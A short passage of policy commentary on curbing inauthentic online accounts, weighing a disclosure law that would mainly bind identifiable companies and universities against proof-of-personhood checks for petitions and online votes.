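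A disclosure law would catch few anonymous operators abroad. It would matter more for companies, consultancies and universities, which can be identified, have legal advisers and have something to lose by breaking it. Several of the best-documented cases came from such organizations. For everyone else, platforms would still have to rely on checking suspicious accounts. Proof of personhood is worth its drawbacks mainly where the number of participants affects the outcome, as in a petition or an online vote, and where people who can't or won't get a credential have another way to be counted.
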